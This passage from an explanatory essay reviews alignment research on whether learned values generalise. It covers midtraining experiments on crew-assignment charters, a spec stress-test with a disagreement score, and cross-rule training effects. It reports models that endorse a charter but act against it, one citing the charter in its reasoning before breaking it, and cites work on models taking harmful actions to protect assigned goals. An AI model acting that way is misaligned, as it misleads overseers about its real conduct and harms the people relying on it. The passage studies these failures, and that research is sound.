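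A concept may also lose its meaning, or fail to guide behaviour, as a system becomes more capable. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that neural networks' bias towards simple functions helps "acting smart" to generalise more than it helps "acting aligned with human values". *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a model with a human-like character would not develop into a superintelligence the way a human would, so it would end up with different values. Nobody can test the second argument directly yet, but experiments on current models can show whether the values a model has learned and can state also determine what it does.

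### Two motives that agree in training

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. It resembles Waterbirds-CC, but with motives instead of features. A language model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can choose the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter that considers qualifications, then favours crews that have had fewer voyages, and never mentions cost.

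Baines and colleagues first trained a base model on documents describing dispatchers with one of the two motives, a step known as midtraining. They then taught it to follow instructions, and finally trained it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In another version, the motives conflicted in 164 of these examples (2%), which favoured the motive that midtraining had not taught. The table shows how the largest model behaved on new cases where the motives conflicted.

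| Motive taught in midtraining | Final training | Choices that followed the motive from midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All examples fit both motives | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favoured the cheapest crew | 13% |
| Cheapest crew | All examples fit both motives | 92% |
| Cheapest crew | 2% favoured the charter | 46% |

When every example fitted both motives, the earlier documents determined which one the model learned. This supports the view that prior knowledge can resolve an ambiguity that the labels leave open. But 164 misleading examples outweighed 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) of midtraining. In CoinRun, moving 2% of the coins made agents more likely to pursue the intended goal, whereas a similar share of misleading examples here made the model less likely to do so.

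A model can have a concept, and even recommend it, without acting on it. The two models taught the charter discussed and endorsed it about equally often in ordinary conversation, but one followed it in 90% of the conflicts and the other in 13%. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would apply rules that appeared in midtraining but not in the final training. The final training demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, this time with examples that clearly favoured the charter. With charter midtraining, the largest model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without it. A 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 26% to 37%.

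This is a limited form of extrapolation, because the midtraining documents contained the two missing clauses and showed models following them. The equivalent in the clinic would be giving the assistant a rulebook with worked examples about children, then training it only on adults. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples for those two clauses with general descriptions, midtraining helped less. The charter always determines which choice follows it, so they could score every answer exactly. They ran most versions only once, and their invented world is much simpler than a clinic.

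### Scoring answers without an answer key

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) instead used realistic requests to look for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request was for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson.

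This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and twelve leading models answered them. There was no answer key. For each scenario, one of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). Zhang and colleagues then used this range as a scale to score all twelve answers automatically. The disagreement score is

D = max( SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2 )

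SD is the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores on a value. If six models score 5 and six score 2, the SD is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of a varied set of about 300,000 scenarios.

D shows whether the models disagree about a request, but not which answer is better. If all twelve made the same mistake, D would be zero. A case like the clinic's could therefore go undetected if every model followed the patient.

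Zhang and colleagues then used three models as judges to check answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five models failed in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues take these shared failures as a sign of problems in the specification. That is plausible if very different answers all break the rules, but some of these requests may just be harder. All five models passed in 17.9% of the high-disagreement scenarios, so quite different answers counted as compliant.

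The judges often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.42. These two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 48% agreement:

(0.70 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.42

Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the specification. This disagreement is part of the result because it shows where the guidance is unclear, whereas that much disagreement between labellers would be a defect in Waterbirds.

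### Whether any of these tests measures extrapolation

*may research note* comes closer to measuring how training on one value affects others. It trained models on one of nine rules at a time, such as "don't use stereotypes" or "don't tell white lies", and tested them on all nine. The effect of training on rule i on behaviour under rule j is

M(i, j) = [ a(i, j) − a(0, j) ] / [ 1 − a(0, j) ]

Here a(i, j) is how often the trained model puts rule j first when it conflicts with another value, and a(0, j) is the same rate before training. If a model avoids white lies 40% of the time before training on stereotypes and 70% of the time after, M is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

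The aim was to predict these effects. The best simple predictor compared the model's internal representations of the two rules, and its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.32 with the real effects. Training a different model and using its results as predictions gave a correlation of about 0.63, so the effects followed a pattern that the simple predictor captured only in part.

A high M isn't necessarily good, because the experiment measures how far training spreads but not whether that spread is desirable. For example, it is unclear whether a model that has learned to avoid stereotypes should also become stricter about white lies. The experiment also doesn't test new environments, which are left to future work.

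The format of the test can also change the result. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' priorities shifted when questions changed from multiple choice to open-ended. Its own experiments keep the same conflict but vary the format, from a single-word answer to a multi-step task with tools. For the clinic, it would matter whether a model only answers that a child's refusal counts or also stops the booking.

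All of these tests measure something useful about value conflicts, but none checks whether a system has found a good new rule for a kind of case its old rules did not cover. For the clinic, one could train a system on adults, test it on cases with children, and compare its answers with those of a large panel. If 60 panel members would postpone the injection and 40 would go ahead, the test could reward the majority answer, the same 60 to 40 split, or the answer that most members could accept. These scoring rules could rank the same systems differently, so the test's designer has to make a value judgement before scoring anything.
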